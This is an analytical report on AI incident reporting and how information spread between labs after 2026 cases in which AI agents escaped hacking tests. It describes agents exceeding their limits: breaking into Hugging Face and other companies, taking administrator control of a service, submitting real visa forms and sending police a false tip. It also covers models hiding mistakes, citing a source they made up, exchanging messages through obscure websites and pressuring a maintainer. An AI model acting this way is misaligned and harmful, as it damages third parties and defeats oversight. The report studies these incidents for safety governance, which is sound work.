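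FLARE-AI is still unproven in practice. At its release, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, which helped the team fix confusing questions. But there is no public count of the reports sent since the release, or of the flaws companies fixed because of them. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

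### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues accepted that the AIID had not become the source of engineering lessons its founders wanted, and used it instead to study how people react when AI causes harm. They found that a response was less likely when the responsible company was obvious.

| | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same organization built and operated the system | About 45% | 33% |
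| Neither the developer nor the operator is known | 9.4% | 29% |

Deepfakes explain most of the second row. Nude deepfakes of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school, but the police had not recovered any of the images, which made it harder to trace who was responsible. Parents organized, the police investigated and the local council spoke out, and the database tagged 21 responses. Other people stepped in because there was no company to complain to, not because anonymous offenders were more accountable than Microsoft or Tesla.

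The study also suggests, more tentatively, that companies respond better when the victim is an organization. Microsoft answered the public anger over Tay with a blog post, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its AI products harmed an organization. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and all the study's findings about responses come from only 48 incidents.

Wei and Heim's framework helps explain why the databases get so little from companies. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who may learn the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The AIID is meant to help engineers learn, but it publishes companies' failures under their names and cannot demand an explanation or offer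 protection in return. A company therefore gains little from filling in the response form except a chance to tell its side.

Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems besides independent databases. Wei and Heim also recommend several channels for people who see different parts of a problem. In American aviation, one study estimated that the FAA received reports of 91 percent of collisions with wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. An AI equivalent might have separate channels for lab engineers, businesses that build products on the labs' models, and users.

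### How far the aviation comparison holds

According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry examines its failures. But aviation had several tools that the AI databases lack.

Official investigators are the most important source of information about incidents. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, they published detailed reports on the crash. Richards and colleagues cite a researcher who used the public record of that crash to identify 24 sources of risk, including organizational ones. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have had no such investigation.

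The AIID accepts near misses, but its rules exclude many of those a lab would know about. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the event counts because somebody outside the system prevented the harm. An event usually doesn't count if the system's built-in safeguard worked as designed, and neither do errors that occur only in testing. These rules keep trivial malfunctions out of a public archive, but they also exclude much of what a lab could teach its competitors. The pilots' reporting system, by contrast, concentrates on mistakes that did no harm.

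The databases also lack logs, so they can't show how often a system fails per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AIID they found two matching cases for 2024 and 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the increase presumably came from a few entries that each summarized many cases, including one based on figures OpenAI had released about its own users. A single disclosure by a company with logs can add more cases to the count than years of news stories.

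News coverage also filters what the databases contain. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before an incident appears: someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, then the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If, hypothetically, half the remaining incidents passed each step, only one in 64 would appear. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are much more likely to appear than, say, harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that technical failures without a victim seldom become news, and that an entry can take months to appear.

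For these reasons, the databases should not be treated as accident statistics or engineering manuals, but their entries can still reveal patterns. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites studies that used them to identify recurring harms and gaps between the risks developers expected and the harms that occurred. In the 2025 data, 107 of 132 fraud cases involved deepfakes, which is useful for a bank to know even if the true totals are far higher. Comparisons over time can also be fairly reliable if the bias in news coverage stays about the same, though a surge of interest in one kind of harm would make them unreliable.

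The databases' other strength is that companies do not control them, so outsiders can check companies' statements against a separate record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) did this by comparing 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. The databases linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but the study had to leave OpenAI out because it covered only companies registered with the US securities regulator. (A high count may simply mean that a product is popular and newspapers write about it.)

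Some incidents would need an independent record even if every lab were candid. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers often can't observe what happens after people download an open model and run it themselves. They want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or uses such systems, with common standards for describing what went wrong. When a model runs on a lab's own computers, the lab usually has the best evidence and could add the cause and remedy to its existing AIID entries now.

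## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: how the news reached other firms

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The labs had intended the agents to attack only simulated targets. The labs run similar tests, and three of them used the same contractor, so a warning from any one of them would have been useful to the rest. The disclosure dates can be used to check how quickly such warnings reached other labs and who sent them.

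### The attack on Hugging Face

The first company to disclose the break-in was its victim, Hugging Face, which runs a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by a system of AI agents into part of its infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

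According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, its agents got onto the internet during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on July 19. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

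OpenAI therefore went public ten days after the intrusion began and one day after making the connection, which is fast. But its technical report also lists earlier signs of trouble:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal software service. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
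- On July 5, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The first of these signs came 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the last came six days before it. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also said that its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A sharing agreement can't do much here, because a lab can't explain a danger to its competitors until the right people inside the lab understand it.

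Hugging Face's announcement also said that when its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to use a model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers, and by July 21 OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models.

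### Anthropic searches its records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar cases. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, and by the second day it had found three incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into three organizations.

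The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that tests models for AI labs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

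Irregular's other customers included Meta. On August 5, Mann reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the break-in the same day (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026) and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Irregular said the cause was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

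Google's case took much longer to come out. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the relevant labs about the problem in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google confirmed the story on September 18, at least seven weeks after Irregular's notice. A spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

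One of the Gemini break-ins and one of Claude's each began when the model looked for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. If anyone had noticed the first Claude incident when it happened in April, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case of unauthorized actions, by Claude Mythos 5 in a test for which the institute itself had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst instance, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

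### From single announcements to regular reports

OpenAI's next disclosure was less voluntary. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

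Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which carries the Reuters account, adds that OpenAI had acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

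On September 16, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of "misalignment", behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended. Any employee can now flag an event, and safety staff sort the events by complexity into three groups. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outside party, have no deadline. This last group would almost certainly include an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the kind of case other companies most need to hear about.

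The first six reports described models that hid mistakes from users, wrote instructions for later versions of themselves, or uploaded files to the internet without permission. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it put a file online and tried to cite it. The reports give other labs specific behavior to look for, and the AI Incident Database would usually exclude such events. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it warned that they don't show how often its models misbehave. It said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

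Anthropic disclosed more cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In May and August, a Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice visa form but could not load it. It found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay.

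Hearing about another lab's accident helps a lab most with accidents of the same type. In July, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests, because that was where OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, and found the problem within a day. The visa forms and the police tip involved other kinds of work, and Anthropic took months to find the tip.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and whom they told first | When it became public | Delay | What other labs could learn |
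|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which told law enforcement; OpenAI later traced the agents | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's role | 5 days, and 10 for OpenAI's role | Stop a test as soon as agents get online unexpectedly |
| Claude and three organizations | From April | Anthropic, which told Irregular and the victims | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Check that a contractor's test environment is sealed |
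| Claude in the UK institute's test | Before August 4 | The UK institute | August 4 | Unclear | Watch an agent closely if it has internet access |
| Meta's model and one company | Before August 5 | Unclear, but Irregular told the relevant labs in late July | August 5 | Unclear | A fault in a shared test environment can affect every customer |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Spring | OpenAI knew, and outside researchers found it independently | September 4 | Roughly 3 to 6 months | Agents may use obscure websites to exchange messages |
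| OpenAI's first six reports | From October 2025 | OpenAI | September 16 | About 11 months for the oldest | Look for hidden mistakes and invented sources |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Irregular told the relevant labs in late July | September 18 | 110 to 140 days | Don't give a simulated target the name of a real company |
| Claude and the visa forms | May and August | Anthropic, which told the government | October | Up to about 5 months | Block the real website when testing on a copy |
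| Claude and the police tip | July | Anthropic, which told the police | October | 2 to 3 months | Monitor all tests, not only hacking tests |

### What passed between labs in private

No lab is publicly known to have warned the others through the Frontier Model Forum before these cases came out, though confidential warnings would leave no public trace. But Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's public announcement prompted its review, and it did not mention the Forum. If OpenAI had privately told Anthropic in early July that agents had got out of a test environment, Anthropic would probably have started looking before July 23.

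Others in the industry also appeared not to have been briefed. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI shared updates on its blog and at a security conference before publishing its full report 36 days after its first announcement.

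The known private warnings went through suppliers. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in its software, which OpenAI's agents had exploited. A repair would protect JFrog's other customers, perhaps including other labs, but those customers wouldn't learn from it that they should check what their own agents had been doing. Irregular's notice in late July was much closer to what the Forum is supposed to provide, because it went to several competing labs and described a failure in tests like theirs.

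Irregular could notify its customers fairly easily because it already knew what had gone wrong and they needed to know. The labs also did not have to send one another anything, which avoids most of the antitrust worry. This somewhat supports the idea that an auditor with several labs as clients could pass lessons between them. But labs that did not use Irregular would have learned nothing from its notice. The notice also didn't lead Google to tell the public.

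### What the law required

None of the laws in force required a lab to warn its competitors, and California's did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face to the state. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, probably because SB-53, the state's AI safety law, mainly covers events that involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Copying a company's private code falls far short of the first standard, and whether the attack met the second is debatable.

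OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, whose rules cover a wider range of incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, identifies two gaps in the European system. The rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of developers' lessons across the industry.

GovAI concluded in a brief that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through the AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins the day the brief appeared, which suggests that journalists were also a source. The brief makes seven recommendations, each related to something that went wrong, or could have, in 2026.

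| GovAI's recommendation | How it applies to the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have had to report what it found on July 5, six days before its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Nearly all the cases arose in one of these settings |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI arranged its own outside reviews, including one by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research |
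| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic could search its old test runs only because it had kept them |
| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | A lab might have less reason to wait until a journalist calls |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other labs would not depend on a company's decision to publish |

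The first recommendation conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. The events of early July count against that advice. OpenAI had a serious warning and a sharing agreement with five competitors, yet nothing suggests that it told them. A legal duty might not have produced a useful report either, since OpenAI's leaders had not seen how serious the problem was. But the duty would at least have required someone to decide whether the event had to be reported, and that person might have asked what the agents were writing to one another.

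Members of Congress also wanted firmer rules. In an August 7 letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary guidance, and researchers have drafted a voluntary exchange called SAFE.

### Did openness work?

The case for openness rests mainly on Anthropic's response. Anthropic started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement, and three organizations were warned about break-ins they might never have known about. OpenAI had published few technical details by then, but it had said that agents could get out of a test environment everyone thought was sealed, and that was enough for Anthropic to know where to look.

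Anthropic said in its August post that it had decided to strengthen the barriers around its test environments because of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed. It built software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved, since agents often look elsewhere when one can't. It also asked them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that might be false.

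Anthropic also used the details in research. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. The model tended to break out and attack simulated companies. None of the publicly available Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. The Forum has not provided a comparable example of one firm using another's information, and in this case the information was shared through publication.

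The evidence that labs were not open is that they seldom disclosed incidents first. In five of the nine cases in the table, a victim, a journalist, a government tester or an outside researcher did so, and counting RubyGems would make it six of ten. OpenAI knew about the wiki and kept quiet. Google apparently had Irregular's notice for seven weeks. Even Anthropic has left questions open. A second letter from the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not said whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. OpenAI, to its credit, published the warnings it had missed.

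At least one competitor acted within days of a lab publishing news of a break-in, but labs usually published only after an outsider got involved. The disclosures and the responses to them might have started much later if the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring than Hugging Face.

An earlier private warning might have prevented some of the harm. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting online without permission. The second Casar letter dates the incident involving Anthropic's unreleased research model to June. If OpenAI had told the other labs that day in May, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its own April cases by about May 29 and stopped its hacking tests before the June break-in. But Anthropic might not have reacted as quickly to a private message about a few odd test runs, which would have been far less alarming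 than a public announcement that agents had broken into a well-known company.

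## Confidentiality: trade secrets, lawsuits and reports that cannot be made anonymous

When a lab warns its competitors about an escaped agent, the most useful thing it could send is often the agent's log. But the log may reveal how the lab builds its models, contain customers' messages, or show attackers what to try. It may also help someone sue the lab or make the lab look careless. A tool that eases one of these problems may not help with the others.

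| Reason for secrecy | What can ease it | What the recipients lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Limits on use | Technical details that the sender cuts anyway, because it can't fully police the limits |
| Lawsuits | Spoken briefings, or a law that preserves legal privilege | With a briefing, a written record they can search and check |
| Users' private data | Redaction | Sometimes the exact words that set off the failure |
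| Help to attackers | Tiered access and delay | Time, for any firm outside the first tier |
| Reputation | A third-party holder that removes names | Context, and the chance to question the sender directly |

### What a log gives away

Some of the best evidence on trade secrets comes from self-driving cars, whose makers, like AI firms, compete over a new technology and learn a lot from its failures. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people at 12 organizations during 2023. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialized autonomous driving. Most were engineers or researchers who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes.

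All of them saw the benefits of pooling these records. One complained that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area kept driving around collecting the same data. They did not regard privacy as a serious obstacle, since most already blurred people's faces, and the study suggests that it may sometimes be an excuse. They worried more that the records would teach competitors four things:

- **How the company defines danger.** One team had learned to look for a person lying on the ground, a sign that a vehicle had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist.
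- **How it builds its systems.** The data could reveal the design of its sensors, or prototypes it had never released.
- **Where its cars fail.**
- **Who might be liable.** Many of the rare events involved drivers doing something illegal.

The companies had also paid heavily for this knowledge. One had a team of 600 to 700 people in the United States labeling data.

The interviewees were more open to arrangements that kept the data inside the company. One company was working on federated learning, in which several firms train a common model on their own computers and share the improved model instead of the recordings. Several said they would be more willing to share data with university researchers, who could improve a company's reputation without competing with it. Sandhaus and colleagues also propose a shared simulator of dangerous road situations. A company could add a situation to it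 without revealing how its own car responds.

The study is small, and the researchers found interviewees through their own contacts, which may have favored more open people. Few interviewees would have had the final say over what their companies release. Even so, much of the finding probably applies to an AI agent's full log, which can show what tools the lab gave the agent, how the lab graded the agent's work, and the chain of thought that labs hide from customers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that investigators may need a system's proprietary details to reconstruct what happened.

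The finding applies less to jailbreaks. A jailbreak shows that a model fails but reveals little about how the lab built it, which helps explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange jailbreaks while self-driving companies exchange almost nothing. The simulator idea should work well for AI, because a lab can send its competitors a test that recreates the situation. The competitors would learn whether their own models have the problem, but not how the first lab fixed it.

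### When a report becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. But attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the investigators after a cyberattack, hoping to keep the findings out of court.

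Companies can easily lose this protection. According to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases, courts are less likely to protect a report if it recommends repairs, circulates widely among technical staff or goes to outsiders. But another lab would want the recommended repairs and would have to show them to its engineers. Sending only a summary may not be safe either. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2023 ruling in which a company that disclosed a short forensic report lost protection for the full one.

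Lawyers have responded by keeping less in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others, found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, refused to give written findings to insurers or regulators, and increasingly asked for no final report at all. Without a report, the company's own engineers can't learn from it either. *Lessons Lost* (Böhme, 2023) quotes one adviser's estimate that the share of cases with a written report fell from about 75 percent to under 25 percent after a court ordered Capital One to hand over its report. That is one person's impression, but it fits the other interviews.

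In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal communications about why it had deleted two datasets of books, according to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit*. She found that the company had waived privilege by giving a reason for the deletion and then claiming that the reason was privileged. The case concerned copyright, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that explaining part of an accident is riskier than explaining nothing.

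*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability by helping the developer prove it took reasonable care. American courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, even if most companies do less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice.

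Whether documentation helps or hurts a lab depends on how well the lab behaved, and lawyers have to set their policy before they know which kind of case they will face. The tugboat case could also make labs nervous about receiving warnings, because a competitor's warning that a lab ignored would be strong evidence against it if its own model then caused the same accident.

A lab could run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for its engineers, and share only the engineers' findings. Debevoise reports that courts have looked favorably on companies that keep the two truly separate. But the lab would have to pay for both, and plaintiffs could still demand the engineers' findings.

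The 2015 Act offers only limited help. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that its protection of legal privilege does not extend to sharing with private parties such as insurers. It also does not prevent people who sue over the original attack from obtaining the information. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for the whole response to a cyberattack, which a company would keep even if it shared its findings. A similar rule for AI accidents would remove much of the reason to avoid writing reports.

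### Customers' messages and attackers' instructions

Labs sometimes share user data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of the information its members share is technical, but some can include online identifiers, users' prompts, the models' answers and timestamps. The Forum's limits on use also cover this personal data. Redaction can remove a customer's name, but if the customer was trying to get a model to help with a crime, other labs may need the exact wording of the prompts.

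Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that a US federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the news organizations and authors suing it. The judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought it was enough to limit the sample, remove identifying information and restrict how the plaintiffs could use the material. A forum could use the same safeguards, although a lab that shares voluntarily can't tell its customers that a court ordered it to.

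Some developers protect customers' privacy by keeping user logs only briefly or not at all, but this may leave investigators with nothing to examine. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so their logs should contain few or no customer messages, and privacy is a poor reason for withholding information about them.

Information that would help an attacker is sometimes easy to separate from the rest. On December 3, 2026, a judge ordered the release of ChatGPT logs connected to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Head Topics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*. OpenAI had asked the court to keep the logs sealed, but the judge allowed it to withhold only tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. Readers can still learn how the chatbot responded to a dangerous person.

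A jailbreak is harder to redact because other labs need the dangerous text itself for their tests. Labs therefore have to rely on tiered access and delayed disclosure, which leave users of the last firms to be told exposed for longer.

### Six labs and 60,000 pilots

Confidentiality makes embarrassing information easier to share. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that outside reviewers can make developers more open by agreeing to keep their findings confidential. In an online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the writer similarly imagines that a lab's lawyers and press staff might let other labs see safety research that they would not want published.

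A lab may still not want its competitors to know about its mistakes. A shared database can remove the lab's name, as NASA does for pilots, but a lab is much harder to keep anonymous when there are only six at the frontier. Trout and colleagues call anonymizing and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and cite aviation as proof. They may well be right about the many businesses that use AI agents, which the database they have in mind would also cover.

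Suppose the FMF passes on a report without the sender's name. The report describes a hacking test in March in which an agent used a web-browsing feature to send files out of the test environment. In this invented example, four of the six members run such tests, two of them ran one in March, and only one of those two sells a product with that feature. The last column applies the same proportions to 60,000 pilots.

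| What the report has mentioned so far | Labs that fit | Pilots who would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 60,000 |
| The type of test | 4 | 40,000 |
| The month | 2 | 20,000 |
| The product feature | 1 | 10,000 |

Even if each clue were ten times as revealing for pilots, ten pilots would still match the clues. The labs are also easier to identify than the table suggests, because a reader at another member lab knows that her own lab did not send the report and so starts with five candidates.

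Omitting the feature would leave two possible senders, and omitting the month as well would leave four. But recipients would then not know which feature to check. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, and acknowledges that this sacrifices detail.

The sacrifice is much larger in a small industry. If every category had to contain at least five reports, the 126,000 reports NASA expects each year could fill up to 25,200 categories, while six labs sending ten reports each could fill at most 12. All five reports in a category might still come from one lab, so a sensible rule would also require reports from several labs.

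Aggregated reports can still convey the basic warning. If the FMF announced that four of its six members had found agents reaching the internet during tests, the other two would know to check for the same problem, and outsiders could not tell which four were affected. But those two would not learn how the agents had done it.

A neutral analyst could preserve more of the lesson. She could read the full report, question the engineers, build a test that reproduces the failure, and send the other labs only the test. She could also wait for a second lab to report something similar and combine the two accounts, but she shouldn't if the problem is urgent. All the labs would have to trust her with their secrets. Gekker and colleagues argue that a dedicated sharing body would need clear governance, transparent decisions and proof of its value to keep frontier labs taking part.

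Some reports will identify the lab however carefully the analyst edits them. For these, it would be better to name the lab and have the recipients promise not to repeat or misuse the information. Promising anonymity when competitors can easily identify the lab is likely to discourage further reports.

### What the public would not see

Critics of confidential sharing worry that it will hide things the public has a right to know. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares unpublished AI incidents to the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes missing from official records. It notes that data from Transluce, a research group, moved the date of the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. A private channel could leave more incidents unpublished if a lab that had told its competitors felt less pressure to tell anyone else. Kierans and colleagues add that secrecy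 makes it difficult to verify a lab's safety claims or decide who is liable for harm.

Supporters can reply that a forum could publish the lessons without the names, as NASA does. Engineers could still learn from these reports, because they can avoid a mistake without knowing who made it. But the reports would do little to help a customer choose between two labs, or a company find out whose agent broke into its systems. And with only six labs, a lesson detailed enough to be useful may identify the lab that reported it anyway.

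Using separate documents makes the two aims easier to reconcile. Schwarcz and colleagues would pair their new privilege with a requirement that companies publish standardized facts about each attack, which regulators and plaintiffs could use. After a break-in by an AI agent, the lab might have to publish its name, the dates, the kind of system involved and the number of victims. Its engineers' analysis of the cause would stay protected, and the lab could share it with other labs.

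Trout and colleagues, who favor compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, doubt that voluntary schemes alone will ever persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. European aviation law shows that reporting can be compulsory without being punitive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the law combines mandatory and voluntary reports with compulsory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the people who report.

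*Deviant Machines* calls for the public record to count the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. Publishing this count would reveal no training method, customer message or jailbreak, so developers would have almost no reason to withhold it except to protect their reputations. But a lab that watched its agents closely would find more cases than a careless one. To avoid penalizing the careful lab, each count would need to be published with the number of runs the lab had checked.

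## Two new channels: the SAFE exchange and voluntary reports to the US government

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a group of technology companies proposed a confidential exchange for reports of accidents and near misses involving AI agents. In October, the US government began inviting labs to send it similar reports. Both channels are unfinished. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the group when it published its proposal.

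### Who wrote the SAFE draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on July 27, 2026. On August 4, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the alliance's draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for public comment. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). One of these five companies was a victim of the summer's break-ins.

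The alliance's members include Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, Cloudflare, Uber and Visa, and the French lab Mistral has contributed a model that classifies unsafe content, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members. They may have stayed out partly because the alliance campaigns for open AI systems that anyone can inspect and adapt, while they mostly sell access to closed models.

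Most SAFE members use, host or protect AI agents rather than train frontier models. SAFE could therefore collect reports of failures in ordinary business use that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) might never see. A report would also be easier to keep anonymous among 120 organizations than among six.

### What members would report

SAFE would be voluntary to join, but members would accept duties. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have to report any case in which an AI system:

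- gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized

They would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule would have covered Anthropic's three cases, in which the company had told Claude that its targets were simulated.

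Members would have to preserve detailed evidence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories, including the agent's prompts, the steps it took, the tools it used, its permissions and any human approvals. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an agent can see everything the agent does and is like an aircraft's flight recorder.

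The comparison is useful, but pilots who report to NASA send their own descriptions without recordings, while SAFE would combine an account of what went wrong with the machine's record of it. This would give recipients much more context than the government's cyber feed does, but the sender would also reveal more about how its agents work.

### One near miss, from alert to guidance

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to check invoices. The agent can't open a supplier's invoice, so it finds a password in a shared folder and tries to log in to the supplier's server with it. The password has expired, so the login fails, and the retailer's monitoring software raises an alert.

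The table combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe, and assumes that they apply to near misses as well as incidents.

| Deadline | What the draft expects | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations | Tells the supplier about the attempted login |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | Nothing, because the agent saw no customer data |
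| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report | Reports by Friday that the agent could read a folder containing passwords |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Perhaps publishes a short account without naming the supplier |
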